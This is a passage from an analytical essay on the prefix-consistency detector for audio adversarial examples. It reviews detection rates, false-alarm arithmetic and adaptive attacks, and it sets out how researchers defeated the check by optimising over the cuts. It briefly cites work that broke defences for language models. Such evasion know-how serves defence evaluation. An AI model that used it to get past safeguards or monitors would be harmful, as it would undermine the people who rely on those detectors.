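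Formatting also causes revisions. In one model that Shangguan and colleagues examined, 48% of revisions involved capitals, punctuation, spacing or numerals, as when "Call eight" became "Call 800-123-1234". Yang and colleagues didn't have this problem because the DeepSpeech model in the original tests produced only lower-case letters and spaces. An operator with a more modern recogniser should remove formatting before comparing transcripts, and lower-casing won't be enough for numbers.

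Across Shangguan and colleagues' models, the number of revised words ranged from 4% to 37% of the number of words in the final transcripts, depending on the training data and how often the display updated. These figures count every revision made during a sentence, so they don't estimate the effect of a single cut. They do show that even a recogniser designed for live use can revise its transcript of natural speech fairly often.

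### Two meanings of "temporal dependency"

Yang and colleagues introduced temporal dependency as a property of the waveform, but their check measures whether two transcripts agree. In *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency* (2020), Zhang, Yan and colleagues measured it from the waveform itself, using the cross-correlation between an altered clip and the original, which is 1 when the two waveforms have the same shape. Three Carlini–Wagner clips scored about 0.92. Clips from their own attack, which limits the perturbation at each instant to a fixed proportion of the speech, scored at least 0.99. They attribute their clips' success against Yang's check to this similarity.

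How closely a clip's waveform matches the original doesn't determine whether its transcripts agree. A recording of a different natural sentence would have a correlation near zero with the original, yet it would pass the check. Noise that is unrelated to the speech and has a tenth of its root-mean-square amplitude leaves a correlation of 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995, whether or not it changes the transcript. The defender also couldn't measure this similarity without the original recording.

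Zhang, Yan and colleagues tested their clips on Wav2letter+, a convolutional recogniser with no backward LSTM. They compared the results with figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack that match those Yang and colleagues had reported for DeepSpeech. Some of the difference may therefore come from the recogniser rather than the shape of the waveform.

The loose terminology has led to contradictory claims. Zhang, Yan and colleagues say that their attack evades the check by preserving temporal dependency, while Liu and Ditzler say that theirs does so by suppressing it. Liu and Ditzler's objective penalises the recogniser's reliance on its hidden states, which is a property of the network's computation, not a measure of whether the altered waveform resembles the original.

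## How well does the check catch attacks that ignore it?

When attackers ignore the prefix check, it usually catches clips designed to be transcribed as a phrase they chose. It does much worse on clips designed only to garble the transcript. It also flags ordinary speech often enough to be a serious problem for any service where attacks are rare.

### The first test

Yang and colleagues ran the check on DeepSpeech. They took 50 clips from LibriSpeech and 50 from Common Voice and used the Carlini–Wagner attack with the same three target phrases as for the clip about the rats. With the cut at the halfway point, the AUCs were:

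| Detector | Common Voice | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix check, WER | 0.936 | 0.930 |
| Prefix check, CER | 0.916 | 0.933 |
| Prefix check, LCP | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Trained LSTM classifier | 0.712 | 0.645 |

The classifier in the last row is a small neural network, with one LSTM layer of 64 units, that Yang and colleagues trained to tell the two kinds of clip apart. It is a weak baseline. If it was trained only on the clips in this experiment, it had about a hundred from each collection, which is very few for a network that has to learn its own features.

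DeepSpeech's word error rate was much higher on Common Voice than on LibriSpeech (27.5% against 3% with a language model, and 38% against 12% without one). The check still did about equally well on both collections, as one would hope, since its score compares the recogniser's transcripts with each other rather than with the correct transcript.

With only 50 clips of each kind, chance has a noticeable effect on these figures. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the standard error (SE) of an AUC of A measured on n ordinary and n altered clips:

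SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / n²

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates how often two random altered clips both outscore one ordinary clip, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates how often one altered clip outscores two ordinary ones. For A = 0.936 and n = 50, Q₁ is 0.880, Q₂ is 0.905 and the standard error is about 0.026, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.89 to 0.99.

The differences between the two collections, and between WER and CER, are well within that range. LCP's lower score on LibriSpeech is harder to attribute to chance, since 0.806 is more than two standard errors below 0.930.

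The best result in the paper is an AUC of 0.969, for CER with the cut at 4/5. That is only about one standard error above the 0.933 for CER with the cut at 1/2. It is also the highest of fifteen AUCs, from five cuts and three scores, so it probably overstates the true value a little. The evidence that a later cut works better is therefore only suggestive.

Yang and colleagues also tested the check on CommanderSong's altered songs, using a recogniser built with the Kaldi toolkit. The attack's code was not available, so its inventors supplied the clips. The prefix check flagged all of them. The paper reports the number of clips, 25, only for a rounding experiment, but the team presumably used the same clips for the prefix check. If so, detecting 25 out of 25 is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 89%.

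The bigger problem is that the paper reports no results for unaltered songs, and a detector that flagged every song would also have scored 100%. Singing over instruments is difficult for a speech recogniser, so ordinary songs might well fail the check too.

### Seven later recognisers in four languages

Pizarro and colleagues tested the check much more broadly in their DistriBlock experiments. They trained seven recognisers of three designs: two combine wav2vec 2.0 with a CTC output, two are Transformers, and three have an LSTM-based decoder. For each recogniser, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack to alter 100 ordinary clips of at most five seconds.

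They also gave each clip its own target phrase, a sentence from the same collection with as many tokens as the original, instead of reusing a few commands. The attack produced the exact target on 97 to 100 of the 100 clips, depending on the recogniser.

The table gives each recogniser's word error rate on ordinary speech and the check's AUC in three tests.

| Recogniser | Word error rate | Carlini–Wagner vs clean speech | Carlini–Wagner vs noisy speech | Psychoacoustic attack vs clean speech |
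|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 15.7% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| LSTM, English | 5.4% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| LSTM, English, with language model | 4.2% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| wav2vec, Mandarin | 4.4% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| wav2vec, German | 8.7% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 4.8% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Transformer, English | 3.1% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Average | | 0.953 | 0.933 | 0.959 |

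These results support the original ones. The average on clean speech is slightly higher than Yang and colleagues found, and it comes from a different research group using different recognisers and target phrases. The check might do even better on longer recordings, because clips of up to five seconds contain few words. Pizarro and colleagues kept the clips short because attacks on longer ones can take up to an hour each.

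The check's AUC was unusually low on the Italian recogniser, at 0.86. With 100 clips of each kind, the standard error is about 0.027, so the gap to the German recogniser's 0.98 is too large to be due to chance. The Italian recogniser's high error rate is not enough to explain the gap, because DeepSpeech made even more errors on English Common Voice clips and the check still reached 0.94 there. The source of the recordings is not enough either, because the German clips also came from Common Voice.

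The recogniser's design may matter more. The three systems with an LSTM decoder average 0.91, and the other four average 0.98. But language, training data and design vary together across these seven systems, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

#### Noise

Nobody had measured the check on noisy speech before Pizarro and colleagues added background noise and room echo to the ordinary clips. For the English clips, the peak of the added sound was nearly half that of the speech. They compared these noisy clips with the same altered clips as before. The test therefore measures whether noise makes harmless speech look adversarial, but not whether the check can catch an attack in a noisy room.

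Noise impaired detection surprisingly little. It doubled the Italian recogniser's word error rate, from 16% to 32%, but lowered the check's AUC only from 0.86 to 0.82. The AUC hardly changed on the English LSTM without a language model. A recogniser that gets a word wrong because of a passing car will often make the same error when it transcribes the prefix, and the check doesn't penalise errors that appear in both transcripts.

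Results worsened most for the English Transformer, where the error rate nearly quadrupled from 3.1% to 11.9% and the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.94. Some of the new errors must have depended on how much of the clip the recogniser received.

#### Noise that people can't hear

The psychoacoustic attack starts with the Carlini–Wagner attack and then reshapes the perturbation so that louder sounds in the speech mask it from human listeners. The check detected both versions about equally well, with an average AUC of 0.959 for the psychoacoustic attack and 0.953 for the plain one. The check uses only the transcripts, so hiding the perturbation from listeners would help an attacker only if it also made the prefix transcribe correctly, which it evidently does not.

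### Attacks that only garble the transcript

Pizarro and colleagues also tried three untargeted attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the recogniser's gradients. The genetic attack searches for a harmful perturbation by trial and selection, without gradients. Kenansville removes the recording's weaker frequency components. For each attack, the table shows the check's average AUC and the range of word error rates the attack caused across the seven recognisers, relative to the transcripts of the unaltered clips.

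| Attack | Word error rate caused | Average AUC | Range of AUCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 90–126% | 0.743 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Genetic | 18–44% | 0.550 | 0.51–0.60 |
| Kenansville | 41–74% | 0.783 | 0.72–0.90 |

Failed attacks explain only a small part of the check's low AUC of 0.52 against the genetic attack on the English Transformer. Of the 100 altered clips, 23 still gave exactly the original transcript, and no detector that compares transcripts could be expected to notice those. But if the check had done no better than chance on those 23 clips and perfectly on the other 77, its AUC would have been 0.77 + 0.23/2, or about 0.89.

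The check misses attacks mainly because a wrong transcript can still be consistent. Suppose an attack makes the recogniser hear "rats" as "cats" in "then good bye said the rats and they went home". If the first half alone is transcribed as "then good bye said the cats", it matches the start of the full transcript and the score is 0. The check can detect the change only if the recogniser transcribes the first half differently when the rest of the clip is missing. An attack that changes only a few words, as the genetic attack usually does, leaves few places where the two transcripts are likely to differ.

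The check catches targeted attacks far more easily than untargeted ones, because only the full clip is sure to produce the attacker's chosen phrase. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong words, including those the prefix would produce on its own.

This also explains why the amount of damage an attack does is a poor guide to how well the check detects it. PGD ruined more words than Kenansville on every recogniser, yet the check was worse at catching PGD on five of the seven. Kenansville doesn't use the recogniser's gradients. Its clips are missing some sounds throughout, like recordings from a bad telephone line, and the recogniser has to work from what is left whether it receives half the clip or all of it. The check still caught more Kenansville clips than this account would suggest, perhaps because a recogniser relies more on later words when the sound is unclear.

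#### A test from 2025

*Whispering Under the Eaves*, the paper that introduced the privacy tool AudioShield, adds some evidence on universal perturbations, which an attacker computes once and applies to any speech. With the cut at one half, the check's AUC was 0.74 against AudioShield and between 0.76 and 0.81 against three rival attacks. These figures are close to the PGD and Kenansville results.

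The AudioShield paper also varied the limit on perturbation size. Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65 at the halfway cut, and from 0.88 to 0.74 at a cut of 0.75. An AudioShield user can therefore become harder to detect by accepting less protection. The paper first says that a lower AUC means better detection, but then treats AudioShield's low AUCs as evidence that it resists detection. Only the second reading fits the usual meaning of AUC.

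#### An untried attack from 2026

The newer attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) may be even harder to catch. It alters the internal features that a pretrained speech encoder computes from a recording, then turns them back into speech with a vocoder, a network that generates sound from such features. A small Whisper model got 75% of the words in the resulting speech wrong. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, reduced that only to 68%, but it cut the errors caused by PGD from 61% to 16%.

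Liao and colleagues tried eight defences, but not the prefix check. It would probably miss many of the clips whose errors survive filtering, because those errors are unusually stable and the check can't detect errors that stay the same when a clip is cut.

### Rival detectors

The DistriBlock experiments compared the prefix check with three other detectors. The first, noise flooding, measures how much random noise is needed to change a clip's transcript, because an altered clip should need less. The other two are versions of DistriBlock, which examines how the recogniser spreads its probability over possible tokens at each step, because an attack tends to make its predictions less certain. The simpler version takes the median probability at each step, averages these medians over the clip and checks whether the result is typical of ordinary speech. The other version is a small neural network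 trained on 80 ordinary and 80 altered clips.

Average AUCs across the seven recognisers were:

| Test | Noise flooding | Prefix check | DistriBlock, simple | DistriBlock, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, clean speech | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Carlini–Wagner, noisy speech | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Psychoacoustic | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PGD | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
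| Genetic | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Kenansville | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The simple version of DistriBlock performed better on average than the prefix check in every row. Noise flooding performed worse than the check on targeted attacks with clean speech but slightly better in the other four tests. Every detector had trouble with the genetic attack, so the low score on that attack is not unique to comparing prefixes.

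On one recogniser, the Mandarin wav2vec model, the prefix check had the highest AUC of the four detectors in all three targeted tests. Its lead over the simple version of DistriBlock was too small to mean much on clean speech (0.994 to 0.990) but wider on noisy speech (0.98 to 0.96). On the Mandarin Transformer with noisy speech, the check also beat the simple version of DistriBlock and tied with the neural network at 0.98.

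Pizarro and colleagues invented DistriBlock, and inventors usually put more effort into tuning their own method than its rivals. They also picked DistriBlock's best statistic using Carlini–Wagner clips. Neither point seems enough to overturn DistriBlock's advantage, which appears across most recognisers and attacks.

Another detector, *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), is closer to the prefix check. It also compares two transcripts from the same recogniser, but it alters the clip's sound instead of cutting the clip. It rounds the samples, lowers and restores the sampling rate, filters out some frequencies, or rebuilds the audio from a compressed description. Yang and colleagues had tried the first two alterations to recover the original sentence. In WaveGuard, an alteration only has to change the transcript of an adversarial clip and leave that of ordinary speech the same.

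On 100 Common Voice clips transcribed by DeepSpeech, WaveGuard's AUC against the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0.99 with rounding and 1.00 with each of its other alterations. The prefix check's AUC on the same recogniser and collection was 0.936, more than two standard errors lower. Hussain and colleagues tuned the strength of most of their alterations, which may have raised their scores slightly, and they did not run the two detectors side by side.

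Hussain and colleagues also tested WaveGuard on a universal perturbation that several of them had published in 2019, and its AUCs fell to between 0.91 and 0.97. Their explanation is much the same as the one for the prefix check, that such an attack distorts the original transcript instead of aiming for a very different phrase. In the AudioShield paper's test of that attack, the prefix check scored 0.76 with a cut at one half and 0.88 with a cut at three quarters. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but changing the sound seems to be a better test than removing the end of the clip.

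### From AUC to alarms

An AUC of 0.95 sounds close to perfect, but it promises little at the low false-alarm rates that a working service needs. Suppose a detector misses a share m of attacks when its false-alarm rate is f. Any stricter threshold, with fewer false alarms, would miss at least as many. The area lost from the AUC is therefore at least f × m, which gives

m ≤ (1 − AUC) / f

With the average AUC of 0.953, the detector must catch at least about three quarters of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 20%. At a rate of 5%, it could miss up to 94% of them, and below 4.7% it could miss them all. Real detectors are rarely that bad, but only results at actual thresholds would show how many attacks this one misses.

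#### What the strict threshold did

Pizarro and colleagues chose their detection threshold by a rule that was meant to give at most 1% false positives and at least 50% true positives. They report that the prefix check had an accuracy of 86.7% and a false-positive rate of 3% for targeted attacks, averaged over clean and noisy speech. This probably means that the check raised false alarms on 3% of ordinary clips and caught about 76% of attacks.

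In the detailed counts, a "positive" must be an ordinary clip, and a "false positive" an attack that got through rather than a false alarm on ordinary speech. On the Italian recogniser, replacing the Carlini–Wagner attack with PGD raised the false positives from 9 to 36 but left the true positives at 64. False alarms on ordinary speech can't change when only the attack changes. Replacing clean speech with noisy speech lowered the true positives from 64 to 59 but left the false positives at 9. The results for all seven recognisers follow the same pattern.

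The rule was therefore strict about missing attacks, not about disturbing ordinary users. With the labels the right way round, the check caught about 97% of targeted attacks and flagged about 24% of ordinary clips. The percentages for each recogniser were:

| Recogniser | Clean clips flagged | Noisy clips flagged | Carlini–Wagner attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 36% | 41% | 9% |
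| LSTM, English | 34% | 34% | 1% |
| LSTM, English, with language model | 30% | 33% | 7% |
| wav2vec, Mandarin | 5% | 8% | 0% |
| wav2vec, German | 4% | 12% | 0% |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 36% | 35% | 2% |
| Transformer, English | 4% | 18% | 6% |
| Average | 21% | 26% | 4% |

Background noise has a larger effect here than one would expect from the AUCs. It raised the false-alarm rate from 4% to 18% on the English Transformer and tripled it on the German recogniser.

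Some of the high false-alarm rates come from the choice of threshold rather than from the check. On the Mandarin Transformer, the AUC was 0.983, so by the formula above, a threshold with 10% false alarms would have caught at least 83% of attacks. The threshold used was set to miss almost no attacks, which raised false alarms to 36%.

The same thresholds did badly against untargeted attacks. The check caught 54% of PGD clips, 63% of Kenansville clips and 28% of clips from the genetic attack. It also flagged 21% of clean speech, so an alarm was only slightly more likely for a genetic-attack clip than for a clean one. On the German recogniser, where false alarms were rare and no targeted attack got through, the check caught 33% of PGD clips and 13% of genetic ones.

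#### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose one clip in 10,000 is adversarial, and every attack is of the targeted kind that the check handles well. Among 10,000 clips, the check would raise on average 0.97 real alarms and about 2,360 false ones. Roughly one alarm in 2,400 would be real. (Taking the paper's labels literally, with 3% false alarms and 76% of attacks caught, would give one in 400.)

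For the German recogniser on clean speech, about one alarm in 400 would also be real, since it flagged 4% of ordinary clips and missed no attacks. DistriBlock's neural network flagged 7% of clean clips on average in tests against the Carlini–Wagner attack, so about one alarm in 740 would be real. The better detector therefore has a milder version of the same problem.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one clip in 100 were adversarial, about one alarm in 25 would be real. Attacks might be that common if an operator ran the check only on risky requests, such as payments or unlocking a door. The operator could then ask the speaker to confirm any request that raised an alarm. That seems tolerable, whereas interrupting a quarter of all requests to a voice assistant does not.

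Hussain and colleagues also argue that their detector, WaveGuard, needs an extremely low false-alarm rate because legitimate commands far outnumber attacks. They report that it caught nearly all targeted attacks with no false alarms. But a detector that wrongly flags 3% of ordinary clips would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of 100 such clips. If one command in 10,000 is an attack, that 3% rate would produce about 300 false alarms for every attack.

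For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low, a tester would need to run it on about 30,000 ordinary clips without a false alarm. Yang and colleagues used 50 clips from each collection, and Pizarro and colleagues used 100 for each recogniser.

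## Why did the check first seem to withstand attackers who knew about it?

According to Tramèr and colleagues, only about a third of new defences in 2018 were tested against attackers who knew about them. The prefix check was one of the defences tested this way. Yang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks and concluded that even an attacker "knowing every detail" of the method could not get past it. Pin-Yu Chen told TechTalks in 2019 that "the best attacks we could think of" had failed.

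Two of the three attacks failed to produce the attacker's phrase, so they hardly tested the detector. The third got past the check whenever the attacker and defender cut the clip in the same place. The random cut was therefore the only real obstacle, and the paper's figures show that it became less effective as the attacker prepared for more cuts.

### Two attacks that never produced the phrase

The segment attack perturbs only the prefix of the recording. Yang and colleagues hoped that the speech recognizer would then transcribe the prefix the same way with or without the rest.

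The concatenation attack alters the two parts separately and then joins them. In one version, the attacker alters the first part to transcribe as the start of the target phrase and the second part to transcribe as the rest. In the other, the first part should transcribe as the whole phrase and the second part as silence.

These are DeepSpeech's transcripts from one example of each, all with the target "this is an adversarial example":

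| Attack | First part alone | Second part alone | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | this is a agamsa | (not altered) | this is an adversarial losin ver |
| Concatenation, phrase split | this is an | adversarial example | this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift |
| Concatenation, second part silent | this is an adversarial example | (silence) | this is an adernari eanquatete of pepl and sat to work in the loft |

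The segment attack succeeded on one of the 50 clips (2%) from each collection. Yang and colleagues conjecture that, because of temporal dependency, altering the prefix alone is not enough to produce the target. The transcript suggests a simpler reason, which is that the recogniser still transcribes the half of the original speech that the attack left untouched. DeepSpeech had transcribed the end of the original sentence as "lost in reveriey", and its transcript of the altered clip ends in "losin ver". Carlini and Wagner could make speech transcribe as nothing, but they did it by perturbing that speech, whereas the segment attack perturbs only the prefix.

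The idea behind the attack was also mistaken, because the second half affects how the recogniser transcribes the first even when it is left unmodified. The recogniser transcribed the prefix alone as "this is a agamsa", but its transcript of the whole clip began "this is an adversarial". Two of the four words differ, so the check would score the clip 0.5. An attacker also has no reason to leave the second half unmodified, since the check doesn't penalise changes after the cut.

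Yang and colleagues report only that the concatenation attack failed. In their first example, each part worked alone, but the transcript of the joined clip returned to the speaker's own sentence after three words, with "a lift" in place of "the loft". They take this as more explicit evidence that temporal dependency matters, because joining two pieces of ordinary speech does little harm to the transcript.

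The attacker optimised two short clips separately, then joined them and submitted the result. Neither optimisation accounted for how the recogniser would transcribe the joined clip. During optimisation, the recogniser started the second part from an empty state, but in the joined clip it started that part with a state built up from the first. A minimal perturbation stops working under that change, although ordinary speech is still transcribed correctly.

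Another, more mundane cause may be that the perturbations fit one particular division of the audio into frames. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, so only a shift of 320 samples, or a multiple of that, leaves the division unchanged. Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, added up to 0.05 seconds of silence to the start of four Carlini–Wagner clips. DeepSpeech's transcripts then differed from the target by as many as 30 edits.

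In the concatenation attack, the second part has its own frames while the attacker works on it, but after the join its framing continues from the first part. Unless the cut falls on a multiple of 320 samples, every frame in the second part shifts. Cutting only at such multiples would be an easy way to test this.

The shift can't explain everything, though. In the last row of the table, the first part alone gave the whole target phrase, but after the join "adversarial example" became "adernari eanquatete". The frames of the first part had not moved, so the later audio must have changed how DeepSpeech transcribed the earlier words, which fits the explanation based on its backward layer. This result shows only that an attacker has to optimise the clip that the recogniser will receive, not that the check is hard to pass.

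### The attack that worked at a known cut

The combination attack does that, using the objective given earlier, which has one loss for the whole clip and one for the prefix. Tramèr and colleagues, who later defeated the check, wrote that this attack "looked almost exactly like" the one they considered correct.

Yang and colleagues included one or more cuts in the attack's objective and then varied where the defender cut. The table gives the AUCs, which are based on WER except in the last column. They appear to be for LibriSpeech, where the check had an AUC of 0.930 against the ordinary attack when the defender cut at 1/2.

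| Attacker's cuts | Check at 1/2 | Check at 2/3 | Check at 3/4 | Random cut | Random cut, CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.889 | 0.882 |
| 2/3 | 0.932 | 0.611 | 0.956 | 0.879 | 0.890 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.536 | 0.942 | 0.801 | 0.880 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.785 | 0.832 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.742 | 0.811 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.734 | 0.801 |
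| Random | 0.880 | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.875 |

When the attacker and the defender both cut at 1/2, the AUC was 0.607 by WER and 0.518 by CER. With 50 clips of each kind, guessing would give an AUC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests, so neither figure is clearly better than chance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge only that the attack does relatively well here, but the check with a fixed cut, which they used for most of their results, had already failed. A fixed cut is the same for every clip, so an attacker who learns it once can keep using it.

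The attack gained nothing when the attacker prepared for one cut and the defender used another. The AUCs by WER were then between 0.93 and 0.96, no lower than for the ordinary attack, which ignores the check. This was true even when the attacker prepared for 2/3 and the defender used 3/4, a difference of a twelfth of the clip, or about 0.36 seconds at the average length. So a defender who could keep the cut secret would have an advantage.

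Hussain and colleagues, summarising these tests in 2021, describe the attacker as having partial knowledge of the defence. That is fair for the tests where the attacker's cut differed from the defender's, but the attacker who knew the defender's cut knew everything that mattered and beat the check.

### Is the check hard to attack because it has no gradient?

Yang and colleagues argue that even an attacker who knows the cut will find the check hard to attack, because the process is non-differentiable.

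The score has no useful gradient because the number of word edits changes in whole steps. But the transcript of the whole clip also changes in steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack handles that by optimizing CTC loss, which is differentiable, instead.

The same substitute works for the prefix. The score is 0 if the model transcribes the whole clip as the target phrase and the prefix as that phrase's opening words. Each condition has its own CTC loss, and both conditions hold if both losses are close enough to zero.

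Cutting the clip doesn't block the gradient either. The samples before the cut pass through unchanged, so an attacker can use the gradient of the prefix's loss to adjust each of them. That gradient is zero for the samples after the cut. The combination attack, which Yang and colleagues present within a page of making their argument, uses these gradients and so refutes it.

The attack does take more computing time, since each step has to process every prefix as well as the whole clip. For the five cuts in the table, the prefixes add up to 3.55 clip lengths. If time is proportional to length, each step takes about four and a half times as long as in the ordinary attack, so an attack that took an hour in 2018 would have taken more than four hours.

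*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had warned about this kind of argument in February 2018, seven months before the check appeared. Seven of the nine defences it examined seemed strong because their gradients were missing, random or unusable. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly. To get around such defences, an attacker only needs to replace non-differentiable steps with a differentiable approximation and average over any random choices.

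Yang and colleagues cite this work and followed its approach when they broke the defences they had borrowed from image recognition. Yet they counted a non-differentiable step and a random choice as strengths of their own check.

### The random cut

In Yang and colleagues' table, the check with a random cut, drawn between 0.2 and 0.8, gets worse at detecting attacks as the attacker goes from one cut (1/2) to five. The AUC by WER falls at every step, from 0.889 to 0.734. By CER it falls from 0.882 to 0.801, and by LCP from 0.776 to 0.620. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the check with a random cut "appears to be robust in all cases".

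The paper's text describes the opposite trend, with the attacker doing worse as the number of cuts it prepares for grows. That is correct when the defender uses a fixed cut that the attacker has prepared for. At 1/2, for example, the AUC rises from 0.607 with one cut to 0.736 with five, presumably because the optimiser has more conditions to satisfy at once. But against a random cut, which the paper recommended, the attacker does better with each cut added.

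The standard error is about 0.05 at an AUC of 0.734, so the last step or two of the decline could be chance. The whole fall from 0.889 is more than twice its own standard error and is probably real. It also matters in practice, because by the earlier bound on missed attacks, (1 − AUC)/f, an AUC of 0.734 doesn't guarantee that the check catches any attacks at false-alarm rates below about 27%.

The attacker could also have chosen better cuts. All five are at 1/2 or later, but half of the defender's draws fall below 1/2, and the cut at 5/6 is outside the defender's range. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows this range, and such an attacker would have spread the cuts across it.

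#### Where the figure of 0.873 comes from

Yang and colleagues do not include 0.734, or any other result for an attacker with several cuts, in their summary of the adaptive attacks. For the combination attack, they report 0.873 on LibriSpeech and 0.877 on Common Voice, both for an attacker who also chose cuts at random.

Whether this attack is a good test of a random defence depends on how the attacker uses the randomness. The paper doesn't state whether the attacker drew one cut per clip or a new one at every step of the optimisation, but the results suggest one cut per clip. Two independent draws between 0.2 and 0.8 are on average 0.2 apart, which is 0.8 seconds in a four-second clip, and they come within 0.05 of each other only about 16% of the time. An attacker who drew one cut per clip would therefore usually have prepared for the wrong cut, and the AUCs in the bottom row of the table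 (0.880, 0.922 and 0.952 against fixed cuts) are close to those for a single wrong cut.

A competent attacker would average over the draws instead:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · [loss(x + δ, t) + average over k of loss((x + δ)_k, t_k)]

At each step, the attacker draws a few new values of k from the defender's range, computes the gradient for each and moves along the average gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends this method, called expectation over transformation, for any defence that randomly alters its input. The attacker needs to know only the defender's range. Over many steps the perturbation has to work across that whole range, so one would expect it to do at least as well as five badly placed cuts.

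The 0.873 also lacks a baseline. Yang and colleagues give AUCs for the ordinary attack at five fixed cuts, all at 1/2 or later, but none for a random cut. Early cuts leave very few words to compare, so a random cut may well do worse than a fixed one even against an attacker who knows nothing about the check. The three weakest attackers in the table, with cuts at 1/2, at 2/3 and at random, have AUCs of 0.889, 0.879 and 0.873, which differ by less than half a standard error. Perhaps all three AUCs reflect how well the random cut does against any attacker, in which case the attacker in the headline result gained nothing by adapting.

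### Signs that the attack was too weak

Even with five cuts, the check kept an AUC above 0.7 at cuts the attacker had prepared for. This should have raised suspicion, because an attacker who is allowed to add as much noise as necessary can always pass. At the extreme, the perturbation could cancel the original recording and replace it with a real voice reading the target phrase, which would pass as natural speech at every cut. That would not be a hidden command, but it shows that the check's robustness depends only on how loud a perturbation must be to succeed.

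If an attack with no limit on loudness still fails on some clips, the attack is flawed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists such failures as one warning sign of a poor evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues saw this sign in the original test and were confident that the test contained an error. They could not find it because Yang and colleagues had not released the code for their attacks. The released code only scores finished clips.

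The same mistake is still common in other fields. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve recent defences for language models, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of these defences.

Yang and colleagues report no success rate for the combination attack, which makes its results harder to interpret. It's unclear how many of the altered clips still produced the target phrase. If the attack had no effect on a clip, the clip would keep its original transcript and pass the check like any other speech, which would lower the AUC without helping the attacker. A clip that the optimiser left half finished, with garbled text in both transcripts, could raise the AUC.

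They also don't report the attack's distortion, although they do for their attacks on the defences borrowed from image classification. Those attacks needed much louder perturbations, which is a disadvantage for an attacker even when every attack succeeds. If passing the prefix check had required a similar increase in loudness, the check would have had some value despite its AUCs.

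## How did outside researchers defeat the check?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues built a version of the combination attack that produced the target phrase and passed the check every time. They used existing techniques and almost the same objective as Yang and colleagues had tried, but carried out the attack differently.

The outside researchers picked the prefix check because it was the only defence outside image classification that they had seen at three leading machine-learning conferences. They chose the thirteen defences in their study before attacking them and reported on every one, so they did not single out the check because it turned out to be weak.

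### Why the first result looked like a bug

Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because the combination attack did not always fool the detector, even though it had no fixed limit on distortion. A perturbation that replaces the original speech with a real voice reading the target phrase would pass the check. If the two recordings are equally loud, the perturbation's peak is at most twice that of the speech, or 6 dB above it.

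Gradient descent could still get stuck before it finds such a perturbation, but that would be a flaw in the attack and wouldn't show that the defence works. Carlini and colleagues draw the same conclusion in their guide to evaluating defences. They recommend reporting how much distortion an attack needs when its distortion isn't limited, because the success rate of such an attack should always be 100%.

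The rule has since exposed other faulty tests. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) applies it to an image defence whose inventors had reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even with a distortion of 2.0. Pixel values there ranged from 0 to 1, so a distortion of 1.0 is enough to turn any image into any other. A working attack produced the attacker's chosen label 92% of the time with a distortion of 0.25.

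### Two suspected faults

Tramèr and colleagues had two guesses about what had gone wrong. One was that the original objective uses a single constant, c, for both losses, when they would have expected a separate constant for each. If the attack works easily on the whole clip but not on the prefix, the attacker may want to put more weight on the prefix loss alone, but raising a single constant increases both weights.

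This guess was wrong. The outside researchers planned to add a second constant only if their attack needed it, but one was enough. A shared weight may have made the original attack less efficient, but it can't by itself explain the failures.

Their other guess concerned τ, the limit on the perturbation's peak. The Carlini–Wagner code lowers τ by 10% after each success. Tramèr and colleagues, who included one of the attack's inventors, say the code is hard to debug and that several details of this procedure could have caused problems.

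They don't say which details, but one possibility is the test for success. The original code counts an attempt as a success when the whole clip produces the target phrase. If someone adds a loss for the prefix but leaves that test alone, the code will keep lowering the limit, whether or not the clip passes the check, until the limit barely allows the target phrase. The clip it finally saves may not fool the detector. In their version, Tramèr and colleagues lowered the limit only after the whole clip produced the target phrase and the prefix matched it exactly.

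A mistake of this kind would also explain why the original attack did worse at its prepared cuts as the number of cuts grew. Each extra cut adds a condition that the saved clip could violate. But nobody outside the original team can test this explanation, because the attack code is not public.

### What the prefix should say

For a single cut, the new attack minimises

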